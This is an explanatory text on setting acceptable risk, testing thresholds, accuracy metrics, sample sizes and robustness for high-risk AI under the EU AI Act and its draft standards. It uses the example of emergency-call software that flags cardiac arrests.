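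If the provider only has to reach an acceptable level, what it must do depends on where it sets that level. With a limit of one death a year, it can sell the software unchanged. With a limit of 0.5, it must take the first step. With a limit of 0.1, all three steps together are not enough, and it cannot sell the software. A test based on an acceptable level can therefore be the weakest of the three tests or the strictest.

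Under the literal reading of Article 9(5), the provider would have to take all three steps before checking the result against its limit, whereas Teichmann's reading would require only the first two before that check.

The table also leaves out the people the software helps. If quicker sorting of calls saves four other patients a year, a limit of 0.1 would keep the software off the market, and more people would die than if it were sold. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give a similar example from official guidance on medical devices. Reducing the power of an electrosurgical unit, which cuts tissue with electric current, would make it less dangerous, but below a certain level it would no longer work. Medical device law lets the manufacturer take this into account, whereas Article 9 does not mention benefits. The ambulance software provider could include benefits in its own criterion, for instance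 by requiring fewer deaths overall than with dispatchers alone, but an authority might not accept that. The four people saved would also be different people from the one who died, and if the victims mostly came from one group of callers, a lower total number of deaths would hide unequal treatment.

### Why some safety rules can use numbers

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. Each corresponds to a range of failure rates for a safety function, such as cutting off the gas when a burner's flame goes out. For functions that operate continuously or often, the ranges are:

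| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

At level 3, a single device running continuously would fail dangerously about once every 1,100 to 11,400 years. The figure is meaningful because a manufacturer may have thousands of identical devices in use.

IEC 61508, which is often contrasted with standards that have no levels, does not settle how much risk people should accept. If a chemical company decides that a control system may fail dangerously no more than once in 20 million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, the system needs safety integrity level 3, and its engineers must follow the standard's rules for that level. The company has to take the 20-million-hour limit from another source, such as a law, a sector standard or its own policy.

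The failure rates apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. A programming error, by contrast, causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. IEC 61508 prescribes development and testing techniques for such errors at each level, but does not require engineers to calculate a rate. A learned model's errors are more like programming errors, since the model will misjudge the same recording every time.

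EU railway law sets numerical limits for acceptable risk from technical failures. Under Commission Regulation 402/2013, as amended in 2015, the company proposing a new technical system calculates how often the system could fail. If a failure could directly cause an accident with many deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown a rate of at most 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour. For accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷.

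Railway signals and gas valves are easier to regulate this way. Each has a narrow task, so engineers agree on what counts as a failure. The parts are standardised, and companies have recorded their breakdowns for decades. Conditions change slowly, so past failure rates are a fair guide to future ones. Almost everyone also agrees that the harm to prevent is death or injury.

The ambulance software meets only some of these conditions. Its error rate depends on who calls, and a figure from Vienna may not hold in Marseille. A late ambulance is at least a physical harm that the provider can count. In hiring or education, there is no such harm to count. Grozdanovski and De Cooman's *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights* argued that the risks in the Commission's proposal were violations of rights, which are hard to quantify, whereas environmental and health law had dealt with measurable physical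 threats.

ISO 14971 shows that a safety standard can work without setting numerical limits on risk. Its scope contains the same sentence as the draft's, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers", and companies have used it for devices ranging from thermometers to pacemakers. But for all except the lowest-risk types of device, a notified body reviews the manufacturer's risk analysis before sale, and the law requires clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. JTC 21 has borrowed the standard for the AI Act, which lets providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics assess their own compliance.

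### Acceptable harm to rights

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes accepting residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". A toy company can reasonably accept one injury in ten million toys, but it seems harder for a university to justify accepting that its admissions software may violate the right to education of one applicant in a hundred.

Prinzie uses admissions as her example in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on the discussion forum of StandICT.eu, an EU-funded standards project. She writes that many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety but that methods for fundamental rights are lacking, and she asks readers to suggest some. She adds that a system's benefits typically cannot compensate for an infringement of a right. If she is correct, the provider of an admissions system cannot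 justify infringing a rejected student's rights with an argument like the ambulance provider's about the four patients it saves.

The draft offers only non-binding guidance on acceptable interference with rights, but existing law can help decide what is acceptable. Teichmann thinks systematic discrimination caused by a system's remaining bias would probably be unacceptable, whatever criterion the provider had chosen, because it conflicts with the right to non-discrimination. This limit covers the worst cases but doesn't help a university decide whether to accept 50 or 100 wrongful rejections a year if they are spread evenly across all groups.

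### The argument that providers set their own bar

Critics of a standard without levels can put their case in five premises:

1. How well people are protected depends on how much risk the provider may leave in place.
2. Neither the Act nor the draft standard fixes that amount, so the provider does.
3. The provider pays for a stricter limit, while other people suffer most of the harm from a looser one.
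4. For most Annex III systems, no outside body reviews the limit before the system goes on sale.
5. If the Commission cites the standard, a provider that follows it gains the presumption of conformity.

They conclude that the regulated company decides how much risk is acceptable, and that the law then presumes its decision is safe enough. The European Ombudsman had expected CEN and CENELEC to make choices about the appropriate level of safety and rights protection, but the draft leaves the decision on acceptable risk to the companies.

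The fourth premise is the law. The second is accurate for the May 2026 text, and the third is mostly right, although a provider also risks lawsuits and a bad reputation. A large buyer such as an ambulance service can write its own limit into the contract, but a job applicant cannot.

The first premise is too strong, because Article 9(5) requires feasible improvements even from a provider that has met its limit. How much this requirement helps depends on which reading of "feasible" prevails. Whether the fifth premise holds depends on how JTC 21 and the Commission finish the standard. JTC 21 could state in Annex Z of the final version that following the standard does not prove the chosen limit acceptable, or the Commission could cite the standard with a restriction. In either case, the provider would have to defend its limit without the presumption of conformity.

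### What limits the provider's choice

Defenders of the draft are right that no single number could suit both exam-marking software and lift doors, but a standard could set different limits for different kinds of system, or give a rule for deriving them. For example, it could require software that takes over a human task to make serious errors no more often than trained people do. The provider would have to measure both error rates, but it could not choose the limit freely.

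Another reply is that the state of the art already sets a minimum level of safety. The draft defines it much as the Commission does, as accepted good practice, and providers must consider it when deciding whether a system is suitable for the market.

Teichmann argues that this floor rises over time. In his example, AI software balances the load on an electricity grid, and a rare condition could still cause a blackout. If the problem has been solved in similar systems elsewhere, a provider that has not solved it will probably fail the test. If nobody knows how to solve it, the provider can argue that it has done enough until somebody finds a solution.

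Comparing products works well against a provider that lags behind its competitors. If other companies' software underrates 5 cardiac arrests in 1,000, a product that underrates 20 will be hard to defend. The comparison does not help if every product underrates 20. Competitors also may not know each other's figures, because the Act's technical documentation goes to authorities and notified bodies, not to the public.

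Fraser and Bello y Villarino also consider the concept close to circular, since it is unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or define it. If the state of the art is simply what the industry does, it can change for commercial reasons. They cite Google's announcement in January 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take, which they attribute to competition from OpenAI. Even without that problem, the state of the art mainly measures what engineers can do, and some systems might be too dangerous to sell even if nobody can make them safer.

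A provider's own limit on acceptable risk isn't final, because authorities can challenge one that is too generous. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, these authorities have access to providers' documentation, datasets and source code, and can request corrective measures and impose penalties. *Article 82*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, obliges them to require corrective action if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

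The provider's records make such a challenge easier, because they should show whether it raised its limit from 0.5 deaths a year to 1 just after a disappointing test. But most challenges will come after the system is in use, and often after someone has been hurt. Providers have reason to worry about this, because people who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Without a published level of acceptable risk, the authority also has to decide case by case how much is acceptable, so authorities in two countries could reach different answers about the same software.

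Standards and laws for particular sectors could still supply numerical limits. The draft notes that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for managing a particular system's risks. European lift standards already limit the force of a closing door to 150 newtons over most of its travel, so an AI system that controls the doors must stay within that limit even if its camera misses a hand. Medical and railway rules could set similar limits for AI in those fields. Hiring, credit and education have no comparable tradition of safety standards, and providers in those areas assess themselves. Sector standards are therefore least likely to set an acceptable level of risk in the areas where providers have the most freedom to choose their own.

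Critics may also have reason not to want JTC 21 to fill this gap. Many of them think a private committee lacks the legitimacy to make decisions about rights, and setting a maximum rate of wrongful rejections would be such a decision. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that either technologists or standards bodies should decide alone. They wanted regulators to issue guidance on acceptable risk with input from the people affected, or the Commission to adopt common specifications. Where no number is available, they proposed that a provider may refuse a safety measure only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk, with a greater disproportion required for greater risks. For the ambulance software, a health authority could set a maximum rate of cardiac arrests classed as less urgent than they are, and each provider would have to show that its product does not exceed it.

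## Testing: what must be measured, when and against what threshold

A provider that has decided how much risk to accept must then turn that decision into something it can test. In the ambulance control room, the software ranks 20 of 1,000 cardiac arrests too low each year, and one patient dies as a result. Suppose the provider will accept at most one such death every two years. If dispatchers keep catching the same share of errors, the software may rank no more than 10 in 1,000 cardiac arrests too low, so the test threshold is a miss rate of 1%.

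Article 9 requires the provider to set the test threshold before testing. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, and the quality management standard, EN 18286, contain the rules on planning and recording the tests. The accuracy standard, prEN 18229-4, is supposed to cover the measurements, but JTC 21 only registered the project in August 2026.

### Testing, verification and validation

Testing is one of three similar terms that the standards use for different things. The May 2026 draft of *AI Risk Management* defines it as activities that help people discover and evaluate the properties of a "test item". The item can be software, a requirements document or a user guide, so checking whether dispatchers understand the instructions also counts as testing.

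Verification means confirming, with objective evidence, that the system fulfils its specified requirements. The evidence can come from test results, calculations or document reviews.

The October 2025 draft of the quality management standard, *prEN 18286*, defines validation as verification where the requirements "are adequate for an intended purpose", so validation also involves checking the requirements themselves. Both the definition and the draft's example come from the science of measurement. In the example, a laboratory with a good method for measuring nitrogen in water has to validate the method separately for human blood serum.

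Suppose the specification for the ambulance software requires it to recognise 99% of cardiac arrests by the end of the call. The provider plays it recordings of 1,000 real cardiac arrests, which is testing. The software recognises 997, and the provider concludes that it meets the specification, which is verification. Then a dispatcher points out that the software often needs three minutes, while the patient needs chest compressions immediately. The system fails validation because the specification left out speed, and more tests against that specification would not have revealed the problem.

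Machine learning engineers use "validation" differently, to mean checking a model on separate data while they are still adjusting it. The quality management draft warns that the two meanings are not directly related. A provider that reports high "validation accuracy" may therefore not have validated its system in the standard's sense.

Verification is harder when the risk concerns fundamental rights. The October 2025 draft listed some methods, including consulting the people affected, testing protective measures in real conditions and asking independent experts to review the work. It attributed the list to the risk management standard, but when the draft of that standard went to public enquiry in May 2026, its definition of verification no longer included the list. The material may now be in another clause. Even the earlier version only listed what verification "can include", so a provider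 could leave out all of these methods.

### Clause 8 of the risk management draft

Clause 8 of prEN 18228 is about three pages long and has four parts: general requirements, the test plan, testing in real-world conditions, and the monitoring and reporting of tests. Only the headings are free to read, but the draft's definitions explain what the main documents are for:

- The test plan sets out the objectives of the tests and the means and schedule for achieving them. It is a written document in the risk management file.
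- The monitoring process is meant to ensure that testers follow the plan.
- The test completion report summarises the tests that they performed.

Keeping the plan on file makes it harder to hide a bad result. If the provider planned to use 1,000 recordings and reports on 600, an inspector can ask about the other 400.

According to a note to its definition, the report "may contain statistical analysis". Under the definition alone, a provider could report that its software missed no cardiac arrests without explaining how strong that evidence is, even though no misses in 20,000 recordings would be far stronger evidence than no misses in 20. The full clause could be stricter. Annex IV of the Act requires test logs and signed reports, so an inspector should at least be able to count the recordings.

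The clause comes between risk evaluation and risk control, which fits Article 9, under which tests help the provider choose its protective measures. A later heading covers verification of those measures. For example, if the provider adds a rule that puts every unconscious patient first, it will need to check that the rule works and that the extra urgent calls do not delay other patients.

### Clause 8.4 of the quality management standard

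More is public about the quality management standard because its October 2025 enquiry draft is available in full. Before testing, the provider must translate the law into requirements for its own system, including for accuracy and robustness. These requirements must be complete, unambiguous, consistent with one another, and possible to verify or validate.

Clause 8.4 then requires written test plans and procedures for verification. They must:

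- suit the intended purpose and any foreseeable misuse that the provider has identified;
- include methods and "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results;
- follow best practice and be reproducible, in particular by setting out the test conditions.

For validation, the provider must also have documented plans with limits or other measures for accepting the results. The provider must take account of the instructions for use, so if these tell dispatchers to judge each call before looking at the software's ranking, it should test the software that way. It must finish validation before the system goes on the market and repeat it for later modifications, even minor ones. The provider decides how often to validate and must re-evaluate the risks in light of the results.

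These rules are useful because a provider that followed them could not easily invent a pass mark after seeing the results. But the clause does not specify the pass mark, the number of test cases or the testers' qualifications. The draft also allows a provider to use a "suitable" measure that is not numerical, whereas Article 9 of the Act requires probabilistic thresholds.

The draft's table of legal coverage reflects these limits. It links clause 8.4 to the parts of Article 17 on quality control and test procedures but has no entry for Article 15, so following the clause would not create a presumption that a system is accurate.

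The draft recommends that, during validation, the provider consider consulting people affected by the system. It calls it essential to consult workers about software for recruiting or managing staff. If the provider buys test data or evaluation services, it must set criteria for choosing the supplier and monitor the supplier's performance.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the published version at the end of July 2026. The drafters seem to have kept clause 8.4 in place. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) list "V&V gates" under that number in *EN 18286*, their slides for a webinar by the British standards and certification organisation BSI. These gates are verification and validation checkpoints that a system has to pass before the next stage. The slides also refer to clauses 8.8, 8.9 and 9.7, which the enquiry draft did not have, so the drafters changed at least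 part of the structure before the final vote.

The published scope has also changed and now primarily covers organisations that supply high-risk systems, according to the catalogue of iTeh Standards, an online seller of standards. A cross-reference in clause 8.4 needed correcting too, because the enquiry draft referred readers to prEN 18229-2 for more on testing accuracy, and that number is now used for the standard on transparency.

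### Choosing an accuracy metric

To choose a metric, the provider has to decide which errors matter. Suppose the ambulance software flags calls that it suspects are cardiac arrests, so that dispatchers can send help at once. Three common metrics are:

- overall accuracy, the share of all calls that the software classifies correctly;
- sensitivity, the share of real cardiac arrests that it flags;
- precision, the share of its flags that turn out to be cardiac arrests.

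The table compares the software in the example with an invented rival, over a year with 100,000 calls and 1,000 cardiac arrests.

| | Example software | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests flagged | 980 | 800 |
| Cardiac arrests missed | 20 | 200 |
| False alarms | 3,920 | 200 |
| Overall accuracy | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 80% |
| Precision | 20% | 80% |

The rival has better overall accuracy and precision, but it misses ten times as many cardiac arrests. Overall accuracy is misleading here, as it was for the lift doors, because software that never flagged anything would score 99%, more than the example software.

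Sensitivity alone would not be enough either, since software that flagged every call would score 100%. The example software causes about 11 false alarms a day, and each may tie up an ambulance that another patient needs. A sensible provider would set limits for both kinds of error, such as a miss rate below 1% and no more than 15 false alarms a day.

The two columns could describe the same model. Many models give each call a score, and the provider chooses the score above which the software raises an alarm. With a lower cut-off, the software catches more cardiac arrests but also raises more false alarms. A test result is therefore valid only for the cut-off used in the test. If a control room can change the cut-off, the instructions should explain the consequences.

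Precision also depends on the mix of calls in the test. If the provider tests the example software on 1,000 cardiac arrests and 1,000 other calls, there will be about 40 false alarms, and precision will be 96%. In the control room, where other calls outnumber cardiac arrests by 99 to 1, the same software's precision will be 20%. If the provider reported only the first figure, dispatchers would trust the alarms far too much.

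### Declaring the result

Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups of people.

Suppose the provider declares that the software missed 3 of 1,000 confirmed cardiac arrests, that one alarm in five was correct, and that all the recordings came from German-speaking callers. An ambulance service would learn much more from this than from being told only that the software is "96% accurate". A control room in Brussels, for example, would know that it needed more evidence before relying on the software for calls in French.

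The declaration can also protect the provider. If the provider states clearly in it that the software has not been tested on children's voices, a control room that relies on the software for children's calls does so against the instructions. But a provider cannot exclude every difficult caller this way. An ambulance service has to answer everyone who rings, so software that works only for calm, fluent adults may not be suitable for its intended purpose.

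### Standards for measuring accuracy

For now, the accuracy standard, prEN 18229-4, gives providers no help with these choices. According to its abstract on StandICT.eu, it will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector. The transparency standard's abstract is identical except for the subject, so the wording gives little indication of what the experts plan to write.

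More specific methods may come from other documents. Portail Qualité listed these in July 2026:

| Document | Subject | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating computer vision systems | In development |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Evaluating systems that process natural language | In development |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Measuring performance in classification, regression, clustering and recommendation | In development |
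| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | In development |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Assessing the robustness of neural networks | Published |

Computer vision needs its own testing methods because what counts as a correct answer is not always obvious. If a lift camera locates a hand but marks only two of its fingers, one tester might count a success and another a miss. They will get different miss rates from the same images unless a standard specifies how much of the hand the system has to find.

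ISO/IEC 23282 is more relevant to the ambulance software, which has to interpret what callers say. The quality management draft describes it as critical for demonstrating accuracy and robustness in language systems. The draft also says that the Commission will not necessarily cite every supporting standard. A provider could therefore follow ISO/IEC 23282 exactly and gain no presumption of conformity from it.

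One part of the testing series, iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3*, covers verification and validation. It includes simulation as well as formal methods, which prove mathematically that software has a certain property. Engineers could prove that the control room's list never drops a call, but not that the software recognises every cardiac arrest, because nobody can write down exactly what a cardiac arrest sounds like over the phone. They have to test recognition with recordings and decide how many to use.

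### How many emergencies a test needs

Suppose the software has a true miss rate of *p*, and the provider tests it on *n* randomly chosen cardiac arrests. The chance that it recognises each one is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it recognises all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The provider wants to show that the miss rate is below 1%. It therefore asks how likely a perfect result would be if the miss rate were exactly 1%, and chooses *n* so that this chance is at most 5%:

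0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 cardiac arrests with no misses. Here, 95% confidence means that software with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass at most one time in 20. For small values of *p*, the number of cardiac arrests needed is close to 3 ÷ *p*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Miss rate to rule out | Cardiac arrests needed, with no misses |
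|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

A limit of 1 in 100 is practical to test because the control room handles 1,000 cardiac arrests a year and could supply enough recordings in about four months. Collecting enough for a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take 300 years. Testing alone cannot show that the software is that reliable, so the provider would need other evidence or a safeguard that works even when the software fails.

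The Act does not set a confidence level, and a threshold is incomplete without one. To rule out a miss rate of 1% at 99% confidence, a provider would need to test 459 cardiac arrests without a miss, compared with 299 at 95% confidence. If no level is specified, one provider could claim to meet a 1% limit after 50 successful calls and another only after 459.

### What happens when the software misses a few

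If the software misses one cardiac arrest in the test, it can still pass, but only in a larger test. The provider now has to add up the chances of no misses and of exactly one:

0.99ⁿ + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

This requires testing on 473 cardiac arrests if the software misses one, 628 if it misses two, and 1,049 if it misses five. The software that recognised 997 of 1,000 cardiac arrests would pass, because three misses require only 773.

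The provider has to choose the size of the test in advance. Suppose it plans to test 299 cardiac arrests, finds one miss, adds another 174 to reach 473, and declares success if it finds no more misses. The software then has two chances to pass, so software with a miss rate of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A provider that kept extending the test until the figures looked good could make that percentage much higher. The test plan in the risk management file is the main protection, provided it states the sample size and the rule for stopping.

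Good products can also fail small tests. Software that misses 1 cardiac arrest in 200 has half the miss rate the limit allows, but it has a 22% chance of detecting all 299 in the test. Its provider would do better to plan a larger test that allows for several misses. The example software, which misses 2%, would pass the test with 299 cardiac arrests about once in 420 attempts.

### Subgroups and unrepresentative samples

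An average can hide poor results for some callers. Suppose callers are divided by language and age into ten groups of equal size. If the software misses 0.5% of cardiac arrests in nine of them and 5% in the tenth, the overall miss rate is 0.95%, which is within the limit. A very large test of all callers together would confirm that the software passes.

To test whether the miss rate is below 1% in each of the ten groups, the provider needs 299 cardiac arrests per group, or 2,990 in all. But each test has a 5% chance of passing a group whose true miss rate is exactly 1%, so if all ten groups were at that level, the chance of wrongly passing at least one would be 40%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the provider needs 528 cardiac arrests per group, or 5,280 in all.

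Collecting enough test calls is harder for small groups. If 2% of cardiac arrest calls go through an interpreter, the control room receives 20 such calls a year and would need 15 years to collect 299. The provider could combine recordings from many control rooms. It could also use actors, though they may not sound like people in a real emergency. If neither is good enough, the provider can declare that it has too little evidence for this group and send the calls straight to a dispatcher.

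All these calculations assume that the test calls are a random sample of the calls the software will receive. Suppose a fifth of real cardiac arrest calls come from people who sound calm, and the software misses 8% of these but only 0.5% of the rest. Its true miss rate is 2%. If calm callers make up only 2% of the recordings, the test will show a miss rate of about 0.65%. Adding more recordings from the same source would not correct this figure, but it would make the provider more confident in it.

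The recordings must also be independent of one another and of the training data. If a provider makes 20 versions of each of 50 recordings with different background noise, the resulting 1,000 recordings are useful for studying noise, but they do not represent 1,000 separate cardiac arrests. If the model was trained on some of the test recordings, its results on them are weak evidence of how it will perform with new callers.

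A good accuracy standard could deal with most of this without setting a miss rate. It could require providers to state a confidence level, fix the sample size before testing, report results by group and explain how they chose the test cases. An inspector could then compare two products, even if their providers had set different limits. None of the public drafts shows whether JTC 21 intends to require these things.

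### Testing on real people under Article 60

The provider has to try the software in a working control room to find out how dispatchers will react to it during a busy shift, because recordings cannot show this. Article 60 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of Annex III systems to run such trials before the system is on the market, alone or with a future deployer.

The provider first sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, which has 30 days to respond. If it does not, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. Testing may last only as long as necessary, and at most six months. The provider can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why.

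Article 60 includes several safeguards for the people taking part, whom the Act calls subjects:

- They must give informed consent before they take part. Under Article 61, the provider has to explain the purpose, the duration, any possible inconvenience and their rights.
- They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can ask the provider to delete their personal data.
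- Qualified people must oversee the trial.
- It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.
- The provider must give appropriate protection to people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability.

If a serious incident happens, the provider must report it and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the trial. The authority can inspect without notice, and the provider is liable for any damage under the ordinary rules.

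These conditions work well for hiring software, because a company can ask applicants whether they agree to take part and have a recruiter make the real decision. They work badly for emergency calls, because nobody can ask a woman whose husband has just collapsed to read an information sheet, and her husband cannot consent at all. The Act allows tests without consent only in law enforcement, under further conditions. In emergencies, EU law on clinical trials sometimes allows doctors to seek consent after treatment has begun, but Article 61 contains no such rule.

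A provider could let the software rank live calls without showing the results to dispatchers. This would be safer for patients, and the provider might argue that the callers were not taking part in a test. The Act does not settle whether they were, and data protection law would still apply to the calls. The trial would also not show how dispatchers react to the rankings, which was the reason for testing in the control room.

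If people who distrust AI refuse consent, or older applicants withdraw it more often, the remaining subjects are no longer a random sample. The time limit can also leave too few rare cases. In a full year, one control room would handle about 100 cardiac arrests in each of the ten groups, a third of what the simplest calculation requires. The provider would need at least three control rooms of that size, or would have to combine the trial with tests on recordings.

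### Tests in practice

Until the standards are ready, providers have to work from guidance. Spain's AI supervisory authority, AESIA, has issued technical guides based on the country's AI regulatory sandbox, in which companies develop systems under an authority's supervision. Its *quality management system guideline* has a section on examination, testing and validation, separate from its sections on verifying the design and on quality control during development. The guideline follows the structure of Article 17 more closely than the October 2025 draft standard does, because the draft covers quality control and testing in the same clause.

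BSI already offers commercial tests of AI model performance. Naderi and colleagues list the sources for some of its metrics, including the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 4213 and standards for testing biometric systems. Companies can therefore buy tests based on published international methods, even though no harmonised standard for accuracy exists.

Providers carry out their own assessments for most of Annex III, including hiring and emergency calls, so the slides are wrong that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. The slides are correct that a notified body must carry out its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. This safeguard applies to medical devices and some biometric systems, but not to the ambulance software.

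Questionnaires based on Article 9, such as one researchers wrote in 2026 for hiring tools, help providers find gaps in their procedures. They can show that a provider has a threshold and a test report, but somebody still has to run the system to find out whether it meets the threshold.

Researchers in Copenhagen did this before the AI Act existed, with software much like the example. In a study published in 2019, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues ran a model on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls, 918 of which concerned cardiac arrests. The model recognised 84.1% of the cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 72.5%. The model's median recognition time was 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. But only 21% of its alarms were correct, compared with 33% of theirs.

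The team then tested the model on live calls in a randomised trial published in 2021. When the model flagged a possible cardiac arrest, the system randomly either alerted the dispatcher or did not. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of confirmed cardiac arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model had outperformed dispatchers on recordings, but the trial did not show that its alerts helped them. A provider that tested only on recordings would have verified that its model was more sensitive than a dispatcher, but would not have known whether using it would benefit patients.

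## Robustness and resilience: faults, changed conditions and feedback loops

An accuracy test measures how well a system handles the test inputs on working equipment. The ambulance software could recognise 997 of 1,000 recorded cardiac arrests and still fail patients on New Year's Eve, when callers shout over fireworks and a server overheats. Article 15(4) of the Act addresses such conditions by requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible".

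### Four properties in one article

The Act defines neither robustness nor resilience, and Article 15 covers at least four different properties:

| Property | Ambulance software that has it |
|---|---|
| Consistent performance | It misses about as many cardiac arrests in January as in July |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | It recognises a cardiac arrest even if the caller is shouting over fireworks |
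| Tolerance of faults | One server fails, another takes over, and no call disappears |
| Safe failure and recovery | Both servers fail, an alarm sounds, dispatchers take calls in order of arrival, and the list is correct after a restart |

A system can have one of these and lack another. For example, a control room might run the same model on two servers in different buildings. A fire in one building would not affect callers, so the system tolerates faults well. But if the model misjudges people who speak through an oxygen mask, both servers will give them the same wrong ranking. Another product might assess these callers correctly but run on a single server with no alarm. A system can also be consistent and still perform badly, for example if it misses a fifth of cardiac arrests every month.

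*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the unclear wording of Article 15, which requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their life without defining the word. For example, two products that screen emergency calls could each miss 1% of cardiac arrests over a year. One might miss 1% every month, while the other misses 0.45% for eleven months and 7% in December, when half the callers have a cold. Their annual averages would be the same, so a standard would have to specify the period and the groups of callers over which a provider must compare results.

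Nolte and colleagues also distinguish between the system and the model inside it. The Act sets requirements for the system, whereas machine learning researchers mostly measure models. A system with a mediocre model can be robust if a dispatcher or a simple rule catches the model's errors, and a faulty microphone can make a system fail even if its model is excellent. A standard that covered only model tests would miss both cases.

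*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that calling a system robust is also incomplete unless the provider specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it should withstand ("robustness to what"). For example, "the software is robust to noise" is too vague to test, but an assessor could test the claim that its miss rate rises by no more than one percentage point when traffic noise is as loud as the caller's voice.

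### Redundancy, backup plans and handing over to a person

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job. If a server is down 1% of the time, the control room loses its rankings for about 88 hours a year. With two servers that fail independently, both are down only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. But if both share a network connection that is down 0.1% of the time, the connection alone causes almost nine hours of downtime a year.

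Spare servers keep an AI system running when equipment breaks, but they do not prevent wrong answers. AESIA (2025), in its non-binding guide to robustness, describes software that helps Spanish police detect false crime reports. The provider runs it in several data centres so that police stations can always use it. But if the model labels a genuine report as false, it will do so in every data centre. A second model of a different design might catch some of these errors, although models trained on the same data often have the same weaknesses.

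A backup plan keeps the service going by other means when redundancy is not enough, and a fail-safe plan puts the system into a state where it can do little harm. AESIA quotes a recital of the Act that mentions mechanisms that "safely interrupt" operation when the system detects anomalies or goes outside set limits. Interrupting operation works for a lift, which can stop at a floor with its doors open. But emergency calls keep coming when the software is off, so switching it off is safe only if there are enough dispatchers to rank about 270 calls a day without it.

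Providers also need a plan for missing data. In another AESIA example, software that assesses employees for promotion has incomplete records for some of them. It alerts staff to the gaps and produces a second list that fills them with estimates based on colleagues with complete records. The alert is more reliable than the estimates, which may be inaccurate if, for example, the incomplete records belong mainly to people who have been on parental leave.

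A system can also reject inputs that are unlike its training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution inputs. It might measure how far a call is from the closest training recording and leave it unranked beyond a certain distance. Suppose 2,000 of the control room's 100,000 calls a year are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of them but also rejects 5% of ordinary calls. Dispatchers would receive 6,700 rejected calls a year, about 18 a day, and nearly three quarters of these would be ordinary. The software would still rank the other 200 unfamiliar calls in the same way as ordinary ones.

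In December 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, on testing neural networks, the type of learned model behind most speech and image recognition. The draft accepts handing control to an operator as a way to achieve robustness, in which case testers may need to measure how reliably the system detects when to do so. It also treats a model's confidence in its outputs as a sign of robustness, but this is weak evidence on its own because a model can be confident and wrong. For example, a calm woman calling emergency services because her husband has collapsed may sound like thousands of callers with sprained ankles, so the software would not hand the call to an operator.

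A standard could turn each measure into something an assessor can check. The table lists some possible checks, none taken from a published JTC 21 draft.

| Measure | What a standard could require | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A list of every component whose failure would stop the service, including shared power and networks, and a maximum downtime | Switch off each component in a realistic copy of the system and time the interruption |
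| Backup and fail-safe plans | A defined safe state, the conditions that trigger it and the longest time allowed to reach it | Trigger each condition in a simulated busy shift, then restart the system and look for lost calls |
| Rejecting unfamiliar inputs | Limits for unfamiliar inputs accepted and ordinary inputs rejected | Play familiar and unfamiliar recordings that the provider has never seen, and count both kinds of error |
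| Handing over to a person | The warning and information the person receives, and a limit on handovers per person | Run timed exercises with ordinary dispatchers and normal night staffing |

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* suggests similar checks. An assessor would check whether the provider has exposed the system to extreme loads and deliberately caused faults in conditions close to real use, a practice called chaos engineering. These checks establish that the provider did the tests. Repeating a test, such as cutting the power again, would also show whether the backup still works after a year of software updates.

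### When the world no longer matches the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. AESIA distinguishes two forms. The first, data drift, is a change in P(*X*), the mix of inputs *X*. For example, a new housing estate might bring in callers who speak a different language. The second is a change in P(*Y*|*X*), where the same input comes to need a different correct answer *Y*. For example, a report of fever and loss of smell became more worrying in the spring of 2020 because of COVID-19.

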